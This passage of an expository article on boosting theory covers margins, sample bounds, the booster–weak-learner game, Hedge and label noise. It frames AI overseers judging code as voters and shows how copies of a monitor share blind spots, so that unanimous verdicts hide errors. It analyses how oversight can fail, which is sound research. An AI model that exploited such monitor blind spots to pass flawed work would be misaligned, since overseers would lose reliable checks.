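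Reyzin and Schapire replied in 2006 that the whole distribution of margins matters, not just the smallest, as Gao and Zhou (2010) describe in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*. This is a good answer to the experiments on the smallest margin, because a method can raise that margin while lowering many others. It is not enough to explain the ionosphere result, where all the margins rose. Gao and Zhou's own bound takes every margin into account, and later work found it close to the best possible bound of its kind. Even so, the evidence supports margins as a reason why a very large vote need not overfit, but not as a reliable way to predict which of two votes will do better.

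### How many examples boosting needs

The margin bounds left open how much data boosting requires. Larsen and Ritzert (2022), in *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning*, settled this up to a constant factor. To reach an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, a booster needs a number of examples of the order of

d/(γ²ε) + ln(1/δ)/ε.

Halving the target error doubles the number of examples needed, and halving the weak learner's edge over chance can quadruple it. A weak learner with 51% accuracy may therefore need a hundred times as much data as one with 60%. Larsen and Ritzert proved that for some problems no method can succeed with fewer examples, even with unlimited computing time.

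That is the worst case, and common weak learners can be much better. *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners* (da Cunha, Larsen and Zou, 2026) replaces d/γ² with the γ-VC dimension, the size of the largest set of instances for which, however they are labeled and weighted, some weak hypothesis has the required edge. This measures what a vote of the hypotheses can express, unlike the ordinary VC dimension, which is about a single hypothesis. For stumps on a fixed number of features, it grows roughly as 1/γ when the edge is small, so halving the edge only about doubles the data required. It also grows roughly as the square root of the number of features, much faster than the roughly logarithmic growth of the ordinary VC dimension, so a vote of many stumps can be much more flexible than a single stump.

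AdaBoost does not quite achieve the optimal rate. *AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner* (Høgsgaard, Larsen and Ritzert, 2023) constructs a weak learner that makes it fail as badly as possible. AdaBoost gives every training example some weight in every round, so this weak learner can identify which instances are missing from the training set. It returns hypotheses that have the required edge on the training examples but are wrong more than half the time on a selected group of the missing instances. The mistakes accumulate on that group, and AdaBoost can't correct them because it only reweights examples in the training set.

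The damage is limited, however. Høgsgaard proved in 2026 that AdaBoost's error is at most of the order of

d ln(nγ²/d)/(nγ²) + ln(1/δ)/n,

which is only a logarithmic factor worse than the optimum. The proof covers every weak learner that has the required edge on every weighting of the training set and chooses its hypotheses from a class of VC dimension d. A weak learner that meets both conditions can't do more harm than this, even if its designer intends it to.

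Larsen and Ritzert avoided the extra factor by running a version of AdaBoost on many overlapping parts of the data (tens of thousands for a million examples) and taking a vote of the results. In *The Many Faces of Optimal Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2024), Høgsgaard, Larsen and Mathiasen found that five runs are enough to make the average error optimal. Their method splits the training set into five equal parts, runs AdaBoost on each, and takes a majority vote. *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (2025) reduces the number of runs to three.

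Five runs are enough because each one learns from different examples. Suppose AdaBoost, trained on a random fifth of the data, is wrong about a certain program with probability p. The majority is wrong only if at least three of the five runs are, which has a probability of at most 10p³. If p is 0.1, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. Since voting makes errors more likely when p is above one half, the proof has to show that programs with a large p are rare. If they were common, each fifth of the data would contain many of them, and AdaBoost would reach large margins on those too and learn to judge others like them. It can do this only because the weak learner keeps its edge over random guessing when the hard programs have nearly all the weight.

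## Boosting as a repeated game between booster and weak learner

The analysis of AdaBoost shows that an edge on every weighting is enough to produce a vote that classifies every training example correctly, but not whether such a vote could exist without that edge. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, describe boosting as a game between the booster and the weak learner. A theorem about games that John von Neumann proved in 1928 gives the exact relation between the edge and the vote.

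The booster picks one training example and the weak learner picks one hypothesis, neither knowing the other's choice. The weak learner scores 1 if its hypothesis classifies the example correctly and 0 if not. The weak learner tries to maximize this score and the booster tries to minimize it, so the game is zero-sum.

Both players may choose at random. The booster chooses a distribution over the examples, and a hypothesis's expected score is its accuracy on that distribution. The weak learner assigns each hypothesis a probability. These probabilities can also serve as shares of a vote, because the chance that a hypothesis drawn with these probabilities is right about a program equals the share of the vote cast for the correct answer.

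### Three programs and three hypotheses

The smallest interesting case has three programs and three hypotheses, each wrong about a different program.

| Program | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | right | right |
| B | right | wrong | right |
| C | right | right | wrong |

If the players could not randomize, whoever moved second would always win. If the weak learner announced h1, the booster would pick A, and the score would be 0. If the booster announced A, the weak learner would pick h2, and the score would be 1.

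With random choices, the order of moves stops mattering. If the booster moves first and gives each program a weight of 1/3, every hypothesis has an accuracy of 2/3. No other weights can force a lower accuracy, because some program always has a weight of 1/3 or less, and the hypothesis that is wrong only about that program has an accuracy of at least 2/3. If the weak learner moves first and gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/3, it is right about every program with probability 2/3. Any other choice makes some hypothesis more likely than 1/3, and the booster can lower the accuracy below 2/3 by picking the program that hypothesis gets wrong.

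The score is 2/3 whichever player moves first, and this is called the value of the game. The weak learner's edge is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. Each hypothesis alone is wrong about a third of the programs, but two of the three are right about each program, so their majority vote is right about all of them.

### The minimax theorem

Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that every finite zero-sum game has such a value. Let M(x, h) be 1 if hypothesis h is right about example x and 0 otherwise. Let D be a distribution over examples and P a distribution over hypotheses, and write M(D, h) and M(x, P) for the expected scores. Then

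min over D of max over h of M(D, h) = max over P of min over x of M(x, P).

On the left, the booster first chooses the hardest distribution, and the weak learner responds with its best hypothesis. On the right, the weak learner first chooses a vote, and the booster responds with the example on which that vote does worst. The theorem applies to any finite training set because hypotheses can label its examples in only finitely many ways.

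Suppose every distribution has a hypothesis with accuracy at least 1/2 + γ. Then the left side is at least 1/2 + γ, and so is the right side. This means there is one fixed weighted vote in which correct hypotheses hold at least 1/2 + γ of the weight on every example, so the majority is always right. Roth (2024), in *Learning Algorithms From Game Theory II*, works through the case of 51% accuracy, where at least 51% of the vote is right about each example.

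The converse has a short proof that doesn't need von Neumann's theorem. Suppose that, for every example, some fixed vote P puts at least 1/2 + γ of its weight on hypotheses that classify the example correctly, and let D be any distribution over examples. If we draw an example from D and a hypothesis from P, the hypothesis is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ. This probability is the average accuracy on D of hypotheses drawn from P, so at least one hypothesis has accuracy at least 1/2 + γ on D.

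The two conditions are therefore equivalent, with the same γ in both. Shalev-Shwartz and Singer (2009), in *On the Equivalence of Weak Learnability and Linear Separability*, express this in terms of margins, where the margin is the share of the vote that is right minus the share that is wrong. If at least 1/2 + γ of the vote is right, the margin is at least 2γ. No vote can guarantee a larger margin if γ is the largest edge available on every distribution. In the example with three programs, the best guaranteed margin is 1/3.

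For a fixed panel of overseers, this means that some weighted vote is right by a clear majority on every case if and only if, for every weighting of the cases, at least one member has an edge, though not necessarily the same member each time. But the result covers only the cases in the table, and in Breiman's experiments, making the smallest margin on the training cases as large as possible raised the error on new examples.

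### Errors with different costs

The threshold of one half comes from counting false positives and false negatives equally. An overseer of code may have good reason to give missed flaws more weight if they do more harm than false alarms. *Of Dice and Games* (2024) extends the theory to such cases.

Suppose a missed flaw carries a penalty of 1 and a false alarm a penalty of 0.25. Calling each program flawed with probability 80%, without looking at it, gives an expected penalty of 0.2 on flawed and sound programs alike, and therefore on any mixture of them. No other rate of guessing guarantees a lower penalty. If a learner stays below 0.2 by a fixed amount, however small, on every distribution, boosting can reduce the penalty as close to zero as desired. A guarantee of 0.2 or higher is worthless, because blind guessing already achieves it.

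### A program that every hypothesis gets wrong

If we add a fourth program, D, that h1, h2 and h3 all get wrong, the booster can put all its weight on D, and every hypothesis then has an accuracy of zero. The value of the game falls from 2/3 to 0.

The majority vote is still right about A, B and C. If all four programs are equally common, it is right 75% of the time, while each hypothesis is right only half the time. The value measures what a vote can guarantee on its worst example, so it would also be 0 if the fourth program appeared only once in a million programs.

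A weak learner that could reverse its hypotheses would do well on the fourth program alone, but boosting would still fail. The booster would give each of the four programs a weight of 1/4. Every hypothesis and its reverse are each right about two programs, so their accuracy is exactly 1/2. AdaBoost starts with these equal weights, so it would give its first hypothesis a vote of zero and leave the weights unchanged.

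Shalev-Shwartz and Singer give an even simpler way to eliminate the edge. If the same program appears twice in the training set, labeled flawed once and sound once, the booster can put half the weight on each copy. Every hypothesis is then right about exactly one copy, so none beats chance. A single contradictory pair therefore violates the every-distribution assumption, even if a vote could separate all the other examples with a large margin.

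### Hedge and regret

The minimax theorem guarantees that a good vote exists but doesn't give a way to find it. Linear programming can find one when the table is small. In boosting, the table has a column for every hypothesis that the weak learner might return, and the booster sees only the columns it has received so far.

Freund and Schapire had introduced a suitable method in 1995, an algorithm called Hedge. They illustrate it with a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to let his friends bet for him. Before each race he divides a fixed sum among them, and afterwards sees how each one did. He doesn't know in advance which friend will do best, but he wants to lose little more than if he had given that friend all his money.

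Hedge starts by giving each of N friends a weight of 1. After each race, it multiplies each friend's weight by β^ℓ, where ℓ is that friend's loss in the race, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The gambler divides his money among the friends in proportion to their weights. His regret is his total loss minus the total loss of the friend who did best over all the races.

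To bound the regret, consider the sum of all the weights. If the gambler loses Lₜ in race t, the sum shrinks at least by a factor of 1 − (1 − β)Lₜ, which is at most exp(−(1 − β)Lₜ). If his total loss is L, the final sum is at most N exp(−(1 − β)L). The sum can't be smaller than the weight of any one friend, and a friend whose total loss is K has a final weight of β^K. Comparing the two and taking logarithms gives

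L ≤ (ln N + K ln(1/β)) / (1 − β).

With a suitable β, the regret over T races is at most √(2T ln N) + ln N. For 16 friends, this bound is about 77 over 1,000 races, or 0.077 per race, and about 750 over 100,000 races, or 0.0075 per race. The average regret falls towards zero even if an adversary arranges the results after seeing how the gambler has divided his money.

Arora, Hazan and Kale, in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, show that researchers in several fields discovered versions of this update independently, including in game theory in the early 1950s. They also stress that the advisers may be arbitrarily correlated. This is a considerable advantage over the formula for independent voters, but Hedge is guaranteed only to approach the best adviser's accuracy, not to exceed it. Suppose ten overseers judge 10,000 programs, and the correct answer becomes known after each one.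 If the best overseer makes 100 mistakes, Hedge can keep its own expected mistakes to about 124.

### Finding the vote by repeated play

Boosting can be more accurate than any of its hypotheses because it puts Hedge's weights on the examples rather than on the hypotheses. The booster takes the role of the gambler, and the training examples take the role of his friends. In each round, the booster gives the weak learner its current distribution over the examples and receives a hypothesis. An example's loss is 1 if the hypothesis gets it right and 0 otherwise, so the weights shift towards examples that the hypotheses keep getting wrong.

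After T rounds, the total loss of an example is the number of hypotheses that are right about it. The booster's own loss in each round is the accuracy of the hypothesis on the current distribution, which is at least 1/2 + γ. Since the booster's average loss exceeds that of any example by at most its average regret, every example satisfies

share of hypotheses that are right ≥ 1/2 + γ − average regret.

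Once the average regret is below γ, more than half of the hypotheses are right on any given training example, so their unweighted majority vote makes no mistakes on the training set. This gives the figure of about ln(n)/γ² rounds for a booster with fixed updates.

The same inequality proves the difficult half of the minimax theorem for this game. If the weak learner always returns the most accurate hypothesis available, its accuracy is never below the left side of von Neumann's equation. On every example, the correct label therefore receives at least that share of the vote, minus the average regret. The average regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, so the two sides are equal. Freund and Schapire use this argument to prove the theorem for all finite zero-sum games.

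In this example of the game with three programs, β is 1/2 and the weak learner always returns the most accurate hypothesis, choosing the lowest-numbered one in a tie.

| Round | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Hypothesis | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | h1 | 67% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | h2 | 75% |
| 3 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | h3 | 80% |

After the third round the weights are equal again and the cycle repeats. The vote already gives each hypothesis a third, which is the best strategy. The booster's average loss is 74%, compared with 67% with equal weights throughout, so its regret is about 0.07 per round. With β at 0.9 the weights change less, and the regret falls to about 0.01. Smaller updates give lower regret in the long run but take longer to shift weight to the examples that need more of it.

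### How AdaBoost differs from Hedge

AdaBoost is a version of this method in which β changes from round to round. It uses βₜ = εₜ/(1 − εₜ), where εₜ is the weighted error of the latest hypothesis. A good fixed β depends on γ, but AdaBoost doesn't require γ as an input because it computes each βₜ from εₜ.

Freund and Schapire first analyze boosting with Hedge directly, setting β to 1 − γ. They then bound the training error by exp(−γ²T/2), which requires four times as many rounds as the bound for AdaBoost. Part of this difference comes from the analysis rather than the algorithm, since Hazan and Eisenach's bound for a booster with fixed updates requires only about twice as many rounds as AdaBoost's.

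However, AdaBoost may not find the best vote the game allows. In the example with three programs, its first round is the same as Hedge's, because an error of 1/3 gives a β of exactly 1/2. Its next two values of β are 1/3 and 1/5. After three rounds, h1 has 20% of the vote, h2 has 32% and h3 has 47%. The vote is right about every program, but only 53% of its weight is right about C, compared with 67% in the best vote. More rounds don't always close such a gap. Shalev-Shwartz and Singer note that AdaBoost does not always converge to the largest possible margin, and that Rätsch and Warmuth designed a variant that does.

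### When the booster wins

If the weak learner has no edge on some distribution, the booster may find that distribution. Suppose the weak learner always returns the most accurate hypothesis in some class, and in one round that hypothesis has accuracy below 1/2 + γ. By the converse proved above, that round's distribution shows that no vote over the class can put at least 1/2 + γ of its weight on the correct label for every example. Arora and colleagues use the same reasoning for systems of linear constraints, where a weighted combination of the constraints that has no solution proves that the whole system has none.

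Most practical weak learners don't search their whole hypothesis class, so one that fails may just have missed a good hypothesis. A different weak learner might still have an edge on the same distribution.

Repeated play also measures how hard the game is. If the weak learner always returns its best hypothesis, the average of the booster's distributions comes close to the hardest distribution. No hypothesis's accuracy on that average exceeds the value of the game plus the average regret. In the game with the fourth program, where reversals aren't allowed and β is 1/2, that program has 57% of the weight after three rounds, 84% after six and 96% after nine. The weight shows where the hypotheses fail, but not whether the program is difficult or mislabeled.

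Even when the weak-learning guarantee fails, boosting may still classify some examples correctly. In *A Primal-Dual Convergence Analysis of Boosting*, Telgarsky (2011) identifies the largest set of training examples that can be covered by a distribution on which every hypothesis has an accuracy of exactly 1/2. This set is empty exactly when the weak learner has an edge on every distribution. It is similar to the hard-core sets in complexity theory, but its definition is stricter. If the training set contains program A with both labels, along with B and C, the set contains only the two copies of A. A vote that counts h1 twice and h2 and h3 once each is tied on A but right about B and C.

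## Reweighting compared with independent voting copies

A booster and a panel of identical copies both decide by vote. The copies differ only by chance, so their vote is reliable only if they happen to make errors on different programs. A booster changes the training distribution so that the next hypothesis has to make different errors.

### Two routes to the same formula

The bound that Schapire proves for h1, h2 and h3, 3α² − 2α³, is also the error of three independent voters.

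To see why the two agree, suppose h1 has error α. Let a be the share of h1's mistakes that h2 repeats, and b the share of h1's correct answers that h2 gets wrong. Both are wrong with probability αa, and they disagree with probability α(1 − a) + (1 − α)b. If the third voter errs on a share α of the disagreements, the vote errs with probability

αa + α[α(1 − a) + (1 − α)b] = α² + α(1 − α)(a + b).

The formula depends on a and b only through their sum. If h1 and h2 err independently, a and b both equal α, and the formula gives 3α² − 2α³. If h2 makes exactly the same mistakes as h1, a is 1 and b is 0, and the formula gives α, no better than a single voter. In Schapire's construction, D2 puts half its weight on examples h1 gets wrong and half on examples it gets right, so h2's error on D2 is (a + b)/2. The weak learner guarantees that this error is at most α. Reweighting therefore limits a + b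 to 2α, a value that a panel of copies would get only if their errors were independent.

With α = 0.3, the possibilities look like this:

| Relation of h2 to h1 | Both wrong | Disagree | Error of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Independent | 9% | 42% | 21.6% |
| Trained on D2, errs only where h1 errs | 18% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Trained on D2, errs only where h1 is right | 0% | 72% | 21.6% |

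In the last row, h2 misjudges 42% of the original programs, yet the vote is as accurate as a vote of three independent voters who each misjudge 30%.

Real copies often fall between the first two rows. Suppose a second overseer also errs 30% of the time but repeats 60% of the first one's mistakes. Then b is about 0.17 and the vote errs 25.2% of the time, so voting helps only a little more than half as much as it would with independent copies. That figure assumes the third overseer errs on only 30% of the cases where the first two disagree. Boosting trains h3 to meet that condition, but nothing ensures that a third copy will.

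Reweighting can't guarantee much more than independent voters would. Freund proved in 1995 that for every booster there is a learning problem, and a weak learner with edge γ, on which the booster needs at least on the order of log(1/ε)/γ² calls to the weak learner to reach error ε (cited in Prairie and Tan, 2026, *Boosting with List-Decodable Codes*). By the Chernoff bound, about the same number of independent voters is enough to reach that error.

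*The Cost of Parallelizing Boosting* (Lyu, Wu and Yang, 2024) describes a weak learner that shows where such limits come from. For each program, the learner tosses a coin slightly biased towards the correct label, and it returns the results as its hypothesis. If the booster spreads its weight over many programs, the tosses average out and the hypothesis has roughly the required edge, whichever programs the booster emphasizes. (Distributions concentrated on a few programs need a separate argument.) The booster then gets nothing better than a series of independent votes. Independent errors are thus close to the worst case that a booster must handle, whereas voting among copies depends on errors being independent, which isn't guaranteed.

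### Why a copy of the last hypothesis is useless

AdaBoost's update always leaves the latest hypothesis wrong on exactly half of the new weight, and this is easy to prove. Let hₜ have weighted error εₜ. With αₜ = ½ ln((1 − εₜ)/εₜ), AdaBoost multiplies the weights of hₜ's mistakes by √((1 − εₜ)/εₜ) and the weights of its correct answers by √(εₜ/(1 − εₜ)). Before rescaling, the two groups have these total weights:

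- mistakes: εₜ√((1 − εₜ)/εₜ) = √(εₜ(1 − εₜ))
- correct answers: (1 − εₜ)√(εₜ/(1 − εₜ)) = √(εₜ(1 − εₜ))

The αₜ that minimizes Zₜ makes its two terms equal. These terms are the two groups' total weights before rescaling, so after rescaling each group has half the weight.

If the weak learner returned hₜ again, its vote would be ½ ln(1) = 0 and the weights would stay the same. A hypothesis with an edge must differ from hₜ, and we can calculate by how much. Suppose it corrects a share u of hₜ's mistakes and spoils a share v of hₜ's correct answers, both measured by weight. Its accuracy on the new weights is then 1/2 + (u − v)/2, so an edge of γ requires

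u − v ≥ 2γ.

An independent voter with error 1/2 − γ meets this condition exactly, because it corrects a fraction 1/2 + γ of the last hypothesis's mistakes and gets wrong a fraction 1/2 − γ of the examples the last hypothesis got right. A near-copy of the last hypothesis also meets it exactly if it corrects a fraction 2γ of the mistakes and adds no new ones. With γ at 0.01, the next hypothesis could repeat 98% of the last one's mistakes and still meet the condition.

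The condition also applies only to the latest hypothesis. Earlier ones can regain an edge, as the first stump did by the third round of the example with ten programs. Da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Larsen (2024) point out in *Optimal Parallelization of Boosting* that a booster can therefore test its earlier hypotheses on the current weights and call the weak learner only when none has the required edge.

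But the weak learner can't keep alternating between a few similar hypotheses. Suppose X and Y are each wrong about 20% of programs and share half of these mistakes. If AdaBoost receives X and then Y, the shared mistakes rise from 10% of the weight to 25% and then 40%. Y is now wrong on 50% of the weight and X on 58%, so the weak learner must return a different hypothesis. It could return one that is wrong only about the shared mistakes, with 60% accuracy. The next update would then give those programs exactly half the weight, and no hypothesis could be more than 50% accurate without being right about some of them.

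This is much weaker than independence, which would require each hypothesis's errors to be unrelated to those of all the others. The guarantee comes from repeatedly increasing the weight on examples that the hypotheses keep getting wrong, and it depends on a weak learner that can respond to the new weights.

### A blind spot that more votes cannot remove

Consider an overseer that is always wrong about 10% of programs, however often anyone asks. This set of programs is its blind spot. On the rest it errs 5% of the time, at random and independently from call to call. A single verdict is wrong with probability

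0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%.

Someone who knew only the 14.5% and assumed independence would expect voting to work well. The actual results are much worse:

| Number of votes | Expected error if all errors were independent | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 10.1% |
| Unlimited | approaches 0% | approaches 10% |

Five votes remove nearly all of the random errors, and the millionth vote makes no difference to the rest.

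Agreement among the copies is also a misleading sign of accuracy here. Five copies are unanimous on about 80% of programs, including every program in the blind spot, and about one in eight of these unanimous verdicts is wrong. The copies split only on programs outside the blind spot, and when they split, the majority is wrong only about 0.5% of the time. A user who sent only the split verdicts to a human expert would therefore be checking the more accurate group and accepting the errors in the blind spot.

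Now suppose AdaBoost has the correct labels and treats each new set of verdicts from this same overseer as a hypothesis. With a large number of programs, the weights change as follows:

| Round | Weight of the blind spot | Weighted error of the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 34.5% | 37.8% |
| 3 | 45.7% | 48.4% |
| 4 | 47.2% | 49.8% |

The overseer still has an edge in the second round, because new verdicts correct most of the first round's random errors. By the fourth round the edge is almost gone, because the weight of the blind spot approaches 47.4%, the weight at which the overseer is right exactly half the time.

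Reweighting puts more weight on the blind spot, but repairing it requires the weak learner to produce a different overseer when it trains on the new weights. A fixed model that only answers more questions can't do this. For the next round, an overseer that is right 80% of the time inside the blind spot and guesses at random elsewhere would be enough, since its accuracy on these weights would be about 64%. The booster also needs correct labels for programs in the blind spot, where the current overseer's verdicts are all wrong. If it used those verdicts as labels, the blind spot would appear to contain no mistakes and would lose weight.

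### Bagging lies between copying and boosting

Bagging trains each learner on a different random resample of the training examples, then has the learners vote. Copies of a trained overseer differ only in the random choices they make while answering, but bagged overseers also differ in what they learned. A mistake that depends on a few unusual training examples will appear in only some of the bagged overseers, and a vote can remove it if fewer than half of them make it.

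However, bagging doesn't direct the learner towards its mistakes. A resample of 1,000 draws from 1,000 examples omits about 37% of them and repeats others, but each example appears once on average. If programs from the blind spot make up 10% of the training data, they also make up about 10% of each resample, whereas AdaBoost gave them 34.5% of the weight in the second round. A learner that ignores these programs when they are a tenth of its data will probably ignore them in every resample, so bagging probably won't remove the blind spot.

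Kearns's five-bit example shows the same limit. Each run there draws entirely new examples, which resampling only approximates, and the vote still repeats the mistakes that most runs share. Bagging does have the practical advantage that its runs can happen in parallel.

### Producing a right answer and recognizing it

The overseer in the example gives a yes-or-no verdict. When AI systems produce longer work, such as a repair to a program, a selector can look for the best of several attempts instead of a vote combining them. A single good attempt among many bad ones may then be enough.

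*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) divides this problem into coverage and identifiability. Coverage is the probability that at least one attempt is right. Identifiability means the selector has evidence to distinguish a right attempt from a wrong one.

Coverage alone, meaning that the model often proposes good actions, provably doesn't help with selection. For example, a model might propose a hundred actions equally often, where 99 are good and one, chosen in secret, is bad. Most of its proposals are good, but even a million of them give no information about which action is bad. Without some other source of information, no selector can reliably prefer a good action to the bad one.

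Repetition can amplify weak evidence. Suppose that for every pair of one right and one wrong attempt, a comparator chooses the right one with probability at least 1/2 + σ, and that its repeated judgments are independent. After r judgments, the majority is wrong about a pair with probability at most e^(−2rσ²). This bound closely resembles the one for independent voters and has the same weakness, since good average accuracy doesn't help with pairs that the comparator usually gets wrong.

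The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. GPT-5.4 nano, a small language model, made eight independent attempts at each task. The same model then judged the patches individually, discarded those without enough support, and compared the rest in pairs. Hidden tests determined which patches were correct, but the model judging them had no access to the results.

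| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 67.0% |
| Eight attempts, patch chosen by the selector | 76.4% |
| Eight attempts, perfect selection | 79.0% |
| Sixteen attempts, perfect selection | 79.2% |

The selector captured 78.3% of the possible gain over a single attempt, which solved 67.0% of the tasks in a separate run. The average attempt in the pool of eight solved 68.4%, and against that baseline the selector captured about 75% of the possible gain. Of the tasks that the selector failed to solve, 89% had no correct patch among the eight, so better judging could have helped with only the remaining 11%.

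Sunkaraneni and colleagues also generalize the blind-spot arithmetic. If one attempt at a task succeeds with probability q, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^k, which approaches zero as k grows unless q is zero. The failure rate therefore can't fall below the share of tasks with q = 0, no matter how many attempts are made. Using a mixture of models lowers this minimum only if some of them can solve tasks that the others never solve.

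The rise from 79.0% to 79.2% suggests that nano is close to its floor, but the floor could be well below the 20.8% of tasks that remained unsolved. If q is 1% for some task, all sixteen attempts will fail 85% of the time, so the experiment gives only an upper limit on the blind spot.

Majority voting succeeds only when the right answer is the most common one, while a selector can succeed if the right answer appears just once. A comparison on GSM-Plus, a set of mathematical word problems, shows how much this difference matters. A small model solved 49.1% of the problems with one attempt. With eight attempts, majority voting solved 66.9% and pairwise selection solved 75.5%, while perfect selection would have solved 83.6%.

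Selection by pairwise comparison can also do worse than a simple rule. With patches by another model, Gemma-4-31B, it solved 61.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, while choosing the patch that most resembled the others solved 62.6%. With patches by Qwen3.6-27B, giving the comparator access to the code repository raised its measured edge from 0.04 to 0.09 and the share of solved tasks from 67.0% to 69.6%. The patches were the same in both cases, so this is direct evidence that giving the comparator better information matters, apart from the number of attempts.

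If an overseer can only answer "flawed" or "sound", coverage is trivial because one of the two must be right. The whole difficulty is knowing which, and producing more verdicts doesn't add evidence about programs in the blind spot.

### The price of reweighting in time

Copies can run in parallel, so a thousand copies on a thousand machines take about as long as one. A booster can't compute the next set of weights until it has the current hypothesis, so its rounds must run in sequence. With an edge of 0.1 and 1,000 training examples, AdaBoost may need 346 rounds to reach zero training error. If each training run took a day, that would take almost a year on any number of machines.

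Karbasi and Larsen (2023), in *The Impossibility of Parallelizing Boosting*, asked whether a booster could save time by making many calls to the weak learner in each round. The calls in one round may use different distributions, but the booster must choose all the distributions before it sees any of that round's hypotheses. AdaBoost makes one call per round and needs on the order of ln(n)/γ² rounds to reach large margins. Karbasi and Larsen proved that a booster with similar accuracy and far fewer than ln(n)/γ rounds must, in the worst case, make a number of calls that grows exponentially with the VC dimension of the weak hypotheses.

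The proof uses a weak learner that reveals as little information as possible. In the first round, it answers at random on a secret subset containing nearly all the programs and correctly on the few outside it, which is just enough to provide the required edge. The booster can then use the returned hypotheses to identify which programs were in the subset, but not their labels. In the next round, the weak learner does the same with a slightly smaller secret subset inside the first. More calls in the same round don't help much, because the booster has to choose their distributions before it can identify the subset.

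This left room for a moderate saving, since 1/γ is much smaller than 1/γ² (100 versus 10,000 when γ = 0.01). Lyu and colleagues closed most of that gap using the weak learner that tosses biased coins. Each toss gives much less information about a label than a plain correct answer, so the booster needs many more rounds to learn the labels. They showed that even to get below the order of 1/γ² rounds, a booster must make a number of calls exponential in d.

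They also designed a booster that uses bagging inside boosting, making more calls to the weak learner in order to need fewer rounds. In each round, it draws many random samples from the current weights and trains the weak learner on each sample in parallel, which produces a pool of hypotheses. It then makes R ordinary boosting updates without further training, each time searching the pool for a hypothesis that has an edge on the latest weights. Testing a hypothesis takes much less computation than training one. But the weights move away from those that produced the pool, so a larger R requires a much larger pool to make it likely that some hypothesis still has an edge.

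Da Cunha and colleagues improved the analysis and proved a nearly matching limit. Over most of the range, up to logarithmic factors, the best possible trade-off is

p ln t ≈ d ln(n)/γ².

According to this formula, halving the number of rounds means squaring the number of calls in each. A booster that makes 1,000 calls per round would need about a million per round to finish in half as many rounds. Karbasi and Larsen give an algorithm that needs only one round, but the number of calls it makes is exponential in d ln(n)/γ².

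These are worst-case results about weak learners designed to reveal little, and real weak learners may be more helpful. Lyu and colleagues mention experiments in which similar combinations of bagging and boosting worked well. AdaBoost itself faces a stricter worst-case limit. Long and Servedio showed in 2013 that a booster that sets each example's weight using only its label and the earlier verdicts on it, as AdaBoost does, needs on the order of 1/γ² rounds in the worst case, no matter how many calls it makes in each round.

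Prairie and Tan avoid the limit for some learning problems by changing what the weak learner predicts instead of reweighting the examples. Their method groups programs into batches of k, labels each batch by whether it contains an odd number of flawed programs, and trains the weak learner on the batches. Suppose a reviewer is right about each program with probability 0.9, independently, and uses these verdicts to judge batches of ten. The reviewer will be right about only 55.4% of the batches. A small edge over chance on batches can therefore contain a lot of information about single programs. A decoding algorithm, which Prairie and Tan adapt from the theory of error-correcting codes, turns the weak hypothesis into a short list of candidate rules for single programs. At least one of these rules is probably accurate, and it can be identified by testing the candidates on additional labeled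 examples.

When all instances are equally likely, one call to the weak learner is enough, and the learner needs an edge only on that distribution. This doesn't contradict the result that monotone functions are weakly but not strongly learnable under the uniform distribution. The method requires the odd-or-even question about a batch to belong to the same class of problems as the question about a single instance, and for monotone functions it generally doesn't. The batch question is also much harder for the weak learner. A reviewer who judged single programs with 60% accuracy, again independently, would have an edge of only about five in a hundred million on batches of ten.

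## Why random label noise defeats convex boosting algorithms

The guarantees so far assume that the training labels are correct, but labels from people or models usually contain some errors. The simplest model of these errors is random classification noise, in which each program's label flips independently with the same probability η. This noise is mild when η is below 1/2, because the correct label is still the more likely one for every program and a learner with enough data could average out the errors. AdaBoost often fails to do this because its reweighting gives the wrong labels more and more influence.

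Suppose a sound program carries the label "flawed". A hypothesis that detects real flaws will probably call the program sound. AdaBoost counts this as a mistake and raises the program's weight, and then the next good hypothesis makes the same "mistake". If the weighted error is ε, the update multiplies the weight of each misclassified example by 1/(2ε) and every other weight by 1/(2(1 − ε)). With 1,000 programs and a weighted error of 30% in every round, the weights change as follows:

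| Rounds completed | Mislabeled program, "wrong" every time | Program that every hypothesis gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 3 | 0.46% | 0.036% |
| 6 | 2.1% | 0.013% |
| 9 | 9.9% | 0.005% |
| 12 | 45.9% | 0.002% |

After twelve rounds, the one mislabeled program in a thousand has 45.9% of the weight. Any hypothesis that classifies this program correctly has a weighted error of at least 45.9%, so its edge is at most 4.1%. A hypothesis that repeats the wrong label needs to be right on only about 8% of the remaining weight to beat chance. The weak learner can therefore meet its requirement with a rule that is wrong about nearly everything else.

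A booster can't distinguish mislabeled programs from programs in a blind spot, so it raises the weight of both, although it should do so only for those in a blind spot.

### Boosting, bagging and randomization with flipped labels

Dietterich (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, measured how much this matters on real data. The study compared AdaBoost with bagging and randomization, using C4.5, a standard program for growing decision trees, as the weak learner. Randomization trains every tree on the full data but chooses each split at random from the 20 best candidates. Bagging and randomization used 200 trees each, and AdaBoost used at most 100.

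AdaBoost did best on the original data. Across 33 data sets it was significantly more accurate than a single tree on 17 and never significantly less accurate. It beat bagging on eight and lost on one. Dietterich then took nine of the data sets and changed 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels to wrong ones. The table gives AdaBoost's wins, losses and ties on those nine:

| Labels changed | Against a single tree | Against bagging | Against randomization |
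|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6–0–3 | 5–0–4 | 6–1–2 |
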